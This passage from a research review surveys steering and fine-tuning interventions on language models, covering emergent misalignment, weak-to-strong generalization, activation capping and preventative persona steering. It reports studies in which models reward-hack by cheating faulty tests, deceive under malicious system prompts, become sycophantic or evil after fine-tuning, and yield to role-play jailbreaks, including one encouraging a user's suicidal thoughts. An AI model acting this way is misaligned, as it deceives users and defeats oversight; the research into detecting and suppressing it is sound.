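| Gemma 3 4B | 21.7% | 58.3% | 2.4% | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.7% | 33.4% | 5.3% | −12.9 |
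| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9% | 42.5% | 0.0% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −0.1 |

Most models moved less than a third of the way to constant misbehaviour, though how far they moved varied greatly between behaviours. The deception figures are easy to misread because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70 per cent of those questions before training. For example, if a model starts at 60 per cent and moves 42.5 per cent of the remaining distance to 100 per cent, its rate rises to 77 per cent. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad answers caused the shift. But Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes.

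The share of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. On the eight open-ended questions that most earlier studies used, models trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight models. Models trained on insecure code gave none, yet on the broader test they shifted 18 per cent towards discrimination. A short list of questions can therefore miss changes that a broader test detects.

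The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 27B could be due to a ceiling in the method. Three quarters of the model's layers use a different mechanism in place of ordinary attention, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that training had less effect because LoRA did not alter that mechanism. But LoRA did alter the feed-forward blocks in every layer, and in Thinking Machines' experiments, adding LoRA to attention brought no further benefit when those blocks already had it. Full fine-tuning of the same model would help settle the question.

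Because each model received only one dose of each dataset, these results can't show how misalignment grows with training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using models that include Qwen2.5 32B. In most cases, each halving of the training loss added roughly the same amount of misalignment. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, leaving little of this relationship to observe. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that had learned the risky financial advice equally well but was much less misaligned elsewhere.

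Zhang and colleagues also found that average harmlessness scores varied widely between questions, from 73 to 99 out of 100. Partial misalignment is therefore stronger on some questions than on others, although a single average can make it look uniformly mild, as with steering.

### Learning from a weaker model

A model with ample capacity and enough examples can still perform below its ability if the demonstrations are poor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured this by how much of the gap the larger model recovered between the weaker model's score and the "strong ceiling", the score the larger model reaches with correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the weaker model, or weak supervisor, is usually a small model fine-tuned on correct labels.

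If the larger model copied all of its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, it would score the same as its supervisor and recover 0 per cent. It can score higher only if its answers differ from some of the labels it was trained on.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version of this under idealised conditions:

error of the larger model ≤ error of the weak supervisor − disagreement between them

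If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the larger model's error is at most 0.20. The result assumes that the larger model can represent the correct answer and fits the weak labels as closely as its structure allows. Random disagreement would not reduce the error. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the larger model learns the supervisor's mistakes that it can express through its main internal features. Mistakes with a regular pattern are therefore more likely to be passed on than mistakes that look like noise.

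The quality of the demonstrations can matter a great deal. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) trained a stronger model on worked solutions from three weaker ones and measured its accuracy on the test problems:

| Source of the solutions | All solutions | Only those with correct answers | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 29.0% | 46.4% | 42.9% |
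| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 67.6% | 66.0% |

Removing the wrong solutions raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, even though it left fewer examples. Nobody could filter this way in practice, because weak supervision is only necessary when the correct answers are unknown. The paper's own method achieved most of the improvement without using the correct answers. The low scores in the "all solutions" column were therefore mainly due to the demonstrations, not the limits of the stronger model.

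*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposed another remedy, an extra training term that rewards the larger model for staying confident in its own predictions. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the supervisor and the model it trained were closer in size, for instance when both had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 and 7 billion.

The measure can fail when the models are close in ability. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The supervisor scored 89.4 per cent and the strong ceiling was 89.1, so there was no gap to recover. The size of the gap also depends on the test sample. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the gap was 8.2 points on 500 maths problems and 10.8 on 5,000. A gain of 4 points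 would be 49 per cent of the gap on the small test and 37 per cent on the large one.

### Do models drift back towards pre-training?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning has a shallow effect because pre-training uses so much more data. It compares a model to two springs in series, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and the smaller one gives way first. Its theorem states that if the pre-training data is k times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small amount of further training degrades the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. The theorem assumes the model learns from all the datasets together, but in practice it learns from them one after another.

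Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which is "resistance", meaning that it is easier to train a model back towards its starting point than away from it. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backward). The backward loss was lower in every comparison. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, one pair of losses was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but for Llama 2 13B on safety data the smallest difference was 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions use different answers as training data, so the backward loss may be lower simply because the earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

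The other prediction, "rebound", is that a model with more fine-tuning loses its new behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first kind of training scored higher at first, but fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall also got steeper with model size in Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with more pre-training in TinyLlama.

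These models changed because Ji and colleagues trained them on the opposite behaviour, so the fall could reflect the new examples as much as a pull from pre-training. Further training on neutral text would separate the two explanations. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and these findings fit their account better than the rebound experiment does.

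*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory. It argues that examples are most likely to trigger a return when the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets, so choosing examples carefully might preserve more of the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment allows a more direct check, because it compared misaligned models with the original pre-trained model, question by question, on two large sets of questions. If the misaligned models had simply returned to their pre-training behaviour, their scores should have closely matched the pre-trained model's. The scores were significantly correlated in 9 of 12 comparisons, but the average correlation was only 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between questions. The typical score also differed significantly from the pre-trained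 model's in 10 of the 12. Some influence from pre-training seems to remain, but most of the pattern must have another source, such as the content of the fine-tuning data.

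## Can a partial intervention hold down a stronger behaviour?

Weak demonstrations can keep a capable model below its ability, and intervening on its activations can have a similar effect. If a prompt or earlier training already makes a model flatter users heavily, steering it towards moderate flattery might make it flatter them less. Whether this happens depends on the type of intervention, because adding a vector, setting a projection and capping a projection have different effects on an activation that already extends far in the trait's direction.

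### Adding, setting and capping

The table shows the effect of each operation on two tokens whose activations start with projections of 2 and 8 on a trait direction, where p is the original projection. A floor, the reverse of a cap, raises a projection only when it is below the threshold. The formulas for addition, caps and floors come from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026).

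| Operation | New projection | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 2 | 8 |
| Adding 3 | p + 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Setting to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capping at 5 | the smaller of p and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Floor at 5 | the larger of p and 5 | 5 | 8 |

Setting the projection to 5 strengthens the weaker expression of the trait and weakens the stronger one. The cap also lowers the stronger projection but does not change the weaker one. Adding 3 raises both equally, so they stay 6 apart. With a positive steering strength, addition never lowers a projection, however strongly the model already expresses the trait.

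Adding a steering vector can still reduce the behaviour if the text becomes incoherent. A trait score that falls after steering towards the trait therefore has two possible causes. If the experimenter set the projection below its usual value, the answers should stay coherent, and a higher target should restore the trait. If the text has become incoherent, a weaker intervention should restore the trait.

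*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes setting as removing the activation's existing component along the direction and then adding a fixed amount, so the size of the net push depends on the token. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), which studies a speech model, compares this to closed-loop control, as when a thermostat stops heating a room that is warm enough. The push shrinks to zero as the activation reaches the target, and repeating the operation changes nothing. Under addition, the pushes can build up because the model continues from its own steered output.

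Setting the projection has its own drawback, because it erases differences between tokens that later layers may need. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studies models that can answer with or without reasoning at length first, and tries to remove the reasoning that still appears in the non-reasoning mode. At the same dose, subtracting a constant removed more signs of reasoning than setting the projection did and produced fewer repetitive answers, but it also lowered accuracy more. The paper attributes part of the accuracy loss to the missing reasoning and part to ordinary disruption.

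### Trimming the peaks

A cap may suit behaviour that appears in short bursts. Meek and colleagues used one against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose deliberately faulty tests it could pass only by cheating, such as by writing special answers for the faulty questions. It cheated successfully in 42 of 103 transcripts.

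The direction for cheating came from comparing sentences in which the model cheats with sentences in which it declines to. The vectors for the two kinds of sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds mark a decision near the end of a stretch of reasoning. Subtracting one vector from the other removed this shared part. Projections on the resulting direction were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. This suggested that the peaks, which are the only part a cap lowers, might matter more than the average.

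Meek and colleagues report that their interventions significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability. Vectors from the programming tasks also reduced reward hacking in other kinds of task.

### Keeping a model in its usual role

The term "activation capping" comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who used the method to stop models from drifting out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction for that role as follows:

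1. Write five system prompts (standing instructions) for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and have the model answer 240 questions under each prompt.
2. Use an LLM judge to select the answers in which the model fully plays the role.
3. Average the activations over these answers to get one vector for each role.
4. Average the activations over answers that the model gives as its normal self.
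5. Subtract the mean of the role vectors from the normal average.

The result is the Assistant Axis, on which a high projection means that the model is close to its usual role. Steering the models away from this role made them more willing to claim another identity. Qwen, for example, said it had been born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose. Even without steering, the models drifted from their usual role in long simulated conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. In a separate test, a low projection in the first turn of a conversation correlated with more harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52).

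To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues keep the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h + max(τ − p, 0) · v

Here v has length one. With a threshold of 5, a projection of 2 becomes 5 and a projection of 8 stays at 8, so the operation is a floor in the table's terms. A floor on the projection onto the Assistant direction also caps the projection onto the opposite direction, towards other roles, so it can hold down role-play that a prompt strongly encourages.

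Lu and colleagues tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in a large sample of normal and role-played answers. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. They report that the average normal answer lies at about the same point, which is surprising because the normal average should be well above that of the roles. They may have counted percentiles from the Assistant end. A threshold so close to the normal average is likely to alter many normal answers slightly.

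Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once, perhaps because later layers can otherwise move the activation back towards the role. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60 per cent. The jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave about 26 to 35 per cent succeeding.

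Lu and colleagues found no overall loss of capability on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, but they added up the percentage changes, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another. They also chose the layers and threshold using results from these tests and jailbreaks, and the same settings may do somewhat worse on new ones, as Raj found for steering strengths. Capping did reduce harm in separate case studies, including a conversation in which Llama, without capping, encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

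### A threshold calibrated in English

The threshold works only if normal answers mostly lie above it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested this for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. They computed the model's average activation for normal answers in each language, projected it onto the English Assistant Axis and compared it with the English threshold in layers 46 to 53. Only the English average was above the threshold, so in the other 30 languages capping would push the model's average state towards the English Assistant even during normal answers.

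The push would be largest for languages with little text on the web. A language's position on the axis had a rank correlation of 0.83 with its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not test capping in these languages. The extra push could make the model safer, damage its ordinary answers, or do both.

The direction of the axis also varies by language. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each language and found that its cosine similarity to the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains only a small part of this range, since two separate computations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97 and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89. The prompts were unchecked machine translations, which may account for some of the rest.

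The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the threshold does. Yoo and colleagues used ordinary steering against a jailbreak in nine languages, and strong steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent. Each language's own axis was only slightly more effective than the English one. The difference was significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

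### Moving only the tokens that need it

Steering methods can also use a threshold to select which tokens to steer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues compared two such methods with uniform addition on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They trained a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers and used its boundary as the threshold. Both methods leave a token unchanged if its projection is above the boundary.

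- Target-projection steering moves every token below the boundary to one chosen value, typical of honest answers.
- Mirror steering reflects the token across the boundary, so a token far below it moves a long way and a token just below it hardly moves.

This example uses a boundary of 5 and a target of 9:

| Method | Token at 2 | Token at 4 | Token at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
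| Target projection | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Mirror | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Addition pushes the third token further even though it was already well above the boundary. Target projection leaves the third token alone but moves the second past it, so tokens on either side of the boundary can be moved by very different amounts. Mirror steering avoids this abrupt change at the boundary.

Malicious system prompts produced the behaviour that steering had to suppress. In one scenario, the prompt instructed the model to deflect questions about a security flaw it had missed in a code review. At their best settings, all the methods restored much of the lost honesty, scoring about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of 87 to 89. They also restored compassion when a prompt instructed the model to be dismissive, scoring 71 to 78.

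The methods differed mainly in their side effects. At the settings that worked best for honesty and compassion, uniform addition lowered Llama's results on all three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself most in conversations of five or ten turns. Mirror steering preserved ability best and caused the least repetition. Selective steering therefore did not clearly raise the highest trait score, but it achieved a similar score with milder side effects.

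Target-projection steering failed in one case, when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty and the model lost general ability. Tokens from neutral prompts had projections below or close to the boundary, so the method treated ordinary text as dishonest and moved it to the target. The English threshold for capping has the same weakness, because each threshold comes from one kind of text and can misclassify another.

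The selective methods could also hold down a behaviour that fine-tuning had trained into the weights. Training Llama on risky financial advice had lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model with a vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4 per cent with target projection and 74.6 per cent with mirror steering. Both scores are well above the original 56.3 per cent, so steering did more than reverse the drop. Herbster and colleagues did not report results for uniform addition on this test, so these results don't show whether being selective helped.

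### Supplying a trait so that the weights don't learn it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. When fine-tuning data might teach a model the trait, the experimenter adds the trait's vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Simple arithmetic shows why steering a model towards a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it.

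Suppose the model's activations have an average projection of 2, and the training examples call for 8. Without steering, the weights have to supply the missing 6. If a vector supplies some of it, they have less to learn:

| Vector added during training | Change left for the weights | Projection after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 8 |
| 3 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | −3 | −1 |

If the vector adds more of the trait than the training examples require, training pushes the weights the other way, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. This assumes that training closes the whole gap between the steered model's behaviour and the examples, and that the trait lies along a single direction.

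*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this reversal in Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on "evil" answers. It calculated which way the prediction error on each training example would push the activation at layer 20. The push was towards the trait without steering, and away from the trait with the vector at a strength of 2. The push also reversed for five other traits and in three other models.

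The reversal explains only part of the protection. When Grant and colleagues forced the push along the trait direction to be negative in every layer, one pass through the evil answers produced an evil score of 0.5 out of 100 instead of 90.0. Forcing it to be positive produced a score of 97.7 even on normal answers, though it badly damaged coherence. But when they removed that part of the push during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so the vector still gave considerable protection in some other way.

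They also tested two other explanations:

- The vector might act as a cue, so that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. In that case almost any vector should work, but with a random vector of the same length the model kept 98 per cent of the trait, and with a sycophancy vector 95 per cent.
- The vector might "explain away" the trait by making the training examples easier to predict. It did so only up to a strength of about 1. Beyond that, prediction got worse while the protection kept improving. The evil score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

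This second result fits the last row of the table, where the vector supplies too much and training counteracts it. At a strength of 2, the trained model's projection (without the vector) was 7.0 below the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 5.7. The model still scored 33.3 for evil, so it must have learned part of the trait in a form that this projection does not capture.

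A strong vector can also block things the experimenter wants the model to learn. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals. Adding the vector at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8 per cent. At 3 and above, the vector blocked the capitals as well as nearly all of the evil, so preventative steering also has a limit on its useful strength.

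Inoculation prompting is similar, but asks for the trait in the training prompts instead of adding a vector. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the request narrows the gap between the model's behaviour and the examples, so training pushes the model less towards showing the trait everywhere. The two methods differ most when the model already has the trait. When a model that had already learned to be evil was trained further on evil answers, adding the vector during training left its score 61 points lower than training without it. Inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three changed the score by less than 1 point, although Grant and colleagues got modest reductions with a single fixed prompt.

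A LoRA can also supply the trait during fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, froze it during the main fine-tuning and then discarded it. In nine set-ups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait, the LoRA strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. A version that learned when to weaken the LoRA kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were too wide to show that either method is better in general.

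### How much of the trait remains?

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) audited the method on three models and two traits, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning on data that exhibits a trait raised the trait's expression from 4–34 per cent in the original models to 89–100 per cent. The table shows how much expression remained with preventative steering at strength 3, and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, after training at strengths 0 and 3.

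| Model | Trait in the data | Trait remaining | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

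Well over half of the trait remained in every case except sycophancy in Llama. Grant and colleagues similarly found that preventative steering lowered the hallucination score of Qwen2.5 7B only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the models generated text. This "inference-time" steering brought trait expression below 6 per cent in every model, usually with little loss of coherence. It had an easier task than preventative steering, which partly undermines its apparent advantage. Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which had never trained on the trait data, so it had at most 34 percentage points of trait expression to remove. Preventative steering had to counter training that pushed expression to 89 per cent or more. A fair comparison would apply inference-time steering to the fine-tuned models.

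Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, made a comparison of that kind. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training, which also made it hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but they differed in how many of the new facts the model still answered correctly:

| Condition | New facts correct | Gap recovered |
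|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, then inference-time steering | 37% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% | 84% |

For the same reduction in hallucination, inference-time steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not.

Chen and Arditi's success and the audit's partial suppression may both be valid results. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one. Chen and Arditi also trained on true new facts, which encourage a model to hallucinate only indirectly, whereas the audit's training data contained direct examples of the trait and probably encouraged it more strongly. Steering every layer during training on the audit's data would show which difference matters more.

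### Side effects on refusal

In the audit, the hallucination vector changed the models' refusals more than their hallucination. Compliance with HarmBench requests fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, and most of that drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated more than 96 per cent of the time. But on XSTest, another safety test, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43 per cent of unsafe prompts at high strengths.

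Preventative steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. Compliance on HarmBench rose slightly in Llama and did not change in Qwen2.5 14B. On XSTest, compliance fell slightly in Llama but rose from 42 to 59 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B. Coherence stayed the same or improved slightly, and MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so neither measure would have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

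The hallucination vector may have prevented damage instead of making the models more cautious than they were originally. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data, which suggests that the hallucination data had weakened refusal. Tang and colleagues tested refusal only on harmful requests, so the models may also have begun to refuse harmless ones. Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering during training on harmless medical data barely affected MMLU scores, but they did not test refusal. Adding refusal tests on harmful and harmless requests to that experiment would show whether the vector makes a model more cautious when there is no damage to prevent.

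## What happens when two interventions act at once?

Users often want more than one change from a model, such as answers that are both friendlier and shorter. The simplest way to get both is to add two steering vectors. A single vector can already change a behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. In the audit of preventative steering, for example, the hallucination vector also changed refusal. Two vectors can also weaken or strengthen each other's effects, and together they usually move an activation further than either would alone.

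### Why steering vectors overlap

Language models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap. This is called superposition, and the error-correction theory of activation plateaus relies on it. A sheet of paper, for example, has room for only two directions at right angles, and a third has to overlap with at least one of them. If three directions are evenly spaced, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so moving the activation one unit along any of them also moves it half a unit backwards along each of the other two.

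Two concepts can overlap even if they share no features. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber dimensions, combinations of one set of features are generally not at right angles to combinations of another set.

In a high-dimensional space, though, superposition doesn't require large overlaps. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. *ORBIT* (2026) found much larger overlaps between steering vectors at one layer, with a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Overlaps this large probably come from related meanings or from the examples used to compute the vectors. For instance, if the expert examples are mostly long, the expert vector will also point away from brevity.

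*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured how the choice of examples affects emotion vectors in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion vectors came from using recordings of the same speakers. Even with different speakers, the vectors for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, almost as high as the 0.65 between two anger vectors from different speakers. Steering failed for the emotions whose vectors were this close to another emotion's. Better-matched examples could therefore remove some of the overlap, but not all of it.

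### What happens when the vectors are added

Suppose two steering vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, and an experimenter adds both at strength α. Each contributes α along its own direction and αc along the other's:

push along each direction = α(1 + c)

total displacement = α√(2 + 2c)

The table uses a strength of 2.5 for each vector.

| Vectors added | Push along each direction | Change in push | Total displacement |
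|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Two, cosine −0.4 | 1.5 | −40% | 2.7 |
| Two, cosine 0 | 2.5 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Two, cosine 0.4 | 3.5 | +40% | 4.2 |

If two vectors of strength 2.5 have a cosine of −0.4, each cancels 40 per cent of the other's push. Raising both strengths to about 4.2 would restore the push to 2.5, but the total displacement would grow to about 4.6. Two vectors at right angles keep their full push, but together they move the activation 41 per cent further than one does. Five vectors of strength 2.5, all at right angles to each other, would move it 5.6 units. A larger displacement can take the activation further from the activation manifold and make the text less coherent.

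When the cosine is positive, each behaviour instead gets a larger dose than the experimenter chose. If the chosen dose was already near the peak of the dose-response curve, the increase could lower the score.

When two vectors differ in length, the longer one interferes more with the shorter one than the reverse. *ORBIT* found that lengths differ between traits and that the longest vector changes from layer to layer. Suppose one vector has length 10, the other has length 2, and their cosine is −0.4. The longer vector contributes −4 along the shorter one's direction, so the net push there is −2 and the shorter vector's target behaviour moves the wrong way. The shorter vector reduces the push along the longer one's direction by only 0.8, from 10 to 9.2.

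### One merged vector or several layers?

In an early test, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards and away from five behaviours: short-sightedness ("myopia"), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They measured the share of two-option questions on which the model chose the answer matching the behaviour. Steering each behaviour separately worked for four of them but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

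They then merged all five vectors into one and added it at a single layer. They tried both the mean and the sum of the vectors, with and without first scaling each original vector by its own best strength. Most of the merged vectors had weak or erratic effects. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking barely moved, and opposition to immigration often moved the wrong way. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

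Low steering strengths explain part of the weakness. At layer 15, the myopia vector alone worked best for increasing myopia at a strength of 2, but the four ways of merging added it at strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2. Only the sum of the weighted vectors applied every vector at its full strength. Adding that sum increased myopia more than the myopia vector alone did, but subtracting the corresponding sum also increased myopia. Low strength can't explain that reversal, so the vectors must have interfered with one another or disrupted the model more generally.

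Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on myopia and wealth-seeking were about as large as when each was steered separately, but the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

It is less clear why separate layers helped. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream unless later layers remove it, so by layer 15 the total displacement could be almost as large as with a merged vector. But the earlier vectors may have faded by then, or the layers in between may already have acted on them. The separate vectors also had more chances to do well, because Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for them but only one strength for each merged vector.

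### Every pair of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues followed their study of single traits with a test of all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it had reached alone. The labels have these definitions:

- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither has fallen by more than 20 points.
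- A pair is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 and the other has fallen by more than 20 points.
- A pair is destructive if both traits have fallen by more than 20 points.

In total, 64 pairs were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. The table divides them by whether the model already showed each trait strongly without steering (natural) or needed steering to show it (steerable). The combined score adds the two traits' scores, so its maximum is 200.

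| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Only pairs of steerable traits collapsed, including evil with sarcastic, evil with angry, and evil with sycophantic. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor, because at most one trait gave way in pairs that included one.

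However, only three of the 19 traits are natural, so the evidence for anchoring comes from 51 pairs that all include at least one of those three. Some traits may also survive because of how the judge scores them. Loquacious, which appeared in many constructive pairs, means giving long answers that may wander, and a judge could still score text highly for that after it has started to deteriorate.

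The labels are approximate. A pair whose traits each score 40, both alone and together, fits none of the definitions, yet every pair has a label. A pair can also fit two definitions, for example if one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 90 to 30. The definition of a constructive pair requires a combined score of at least 100, but the mean for these pairs was only 106. Either nearly all of them barely qualified, or the labels don't follow the stated definitions exactly. The combined scores depend less on how the pairs were labelled, and they show the same ranking of the three groups.

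### Overlap or overdose?

Opposed vectors can't explain most of the collapses. The mean cosine was 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs. Adding two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 strengthens the push along each by 24 per cent. The destructive examples also seem to pair traits that can easily appear in the same answer, such as angry and evil, unlike somber and humorous, which might not.

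The text may instead have deteriorated because the combined vectors moved the activations too far. Zeng and colleagues did not hold the total displacement constant, and they acknowledge that they ran no controls with random vectors of the same length. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.24 together move an activation 1.57 times as far as either does alone. If each vector's strength already suits a single trait, adding both could take the model past the peak that Bas and Novak found in their dose-response curves.

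The cosines only partly support this explanation. By the same calculation, the displacement would be 1.50 times as large for the average constructive pair and 1.40 times as large for the average dominant pair. Displacement is largest for the destructive pairs, as expected from an overdose, but it is larger for the constructive pairs than for the dominant pairs. The calculation also assumes that the vectors have equal lengths, and Zeng and colleagues did not rescale theirs.

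An overdose should also harm natural traits, because broken text expresses most traits badly. The vector for a natural trait may do less damage because it pushes towards the model's ordinary way of answering, or it may simply be shorter. Two further tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | If the two traits' directions interfere | If the total dose is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the second trait's vector with a random one of the same length | The first trait keeps most of its score | The first trait still falls sharply |
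| Keep both vectors, but shorten their sum to the length of one | Both traits stay low | Both traits partly recover |

Coherence scores for every pair would also help. If two traits collapse while the text stays coherent, an overdose is an unlikely cause.

### Combining a language with a behaviour

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested combinations that are less likely to conflict. They steered Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. One vector changed the language of the answer from English to one of nine others, and a second changed a behaviour, such as how concise the answer was. All vectors had length 1. The language vector acted at an early layer and the behaviour vector at a middle layer, each at a strength that had worked well on its own.

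The researchers scored the combined language and conciseness interventions by the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length, and the relevance of the answers. In all four models, the combination scored lower on average than a prompt asking for concise answers in the same language. Results also varied widely between languages.

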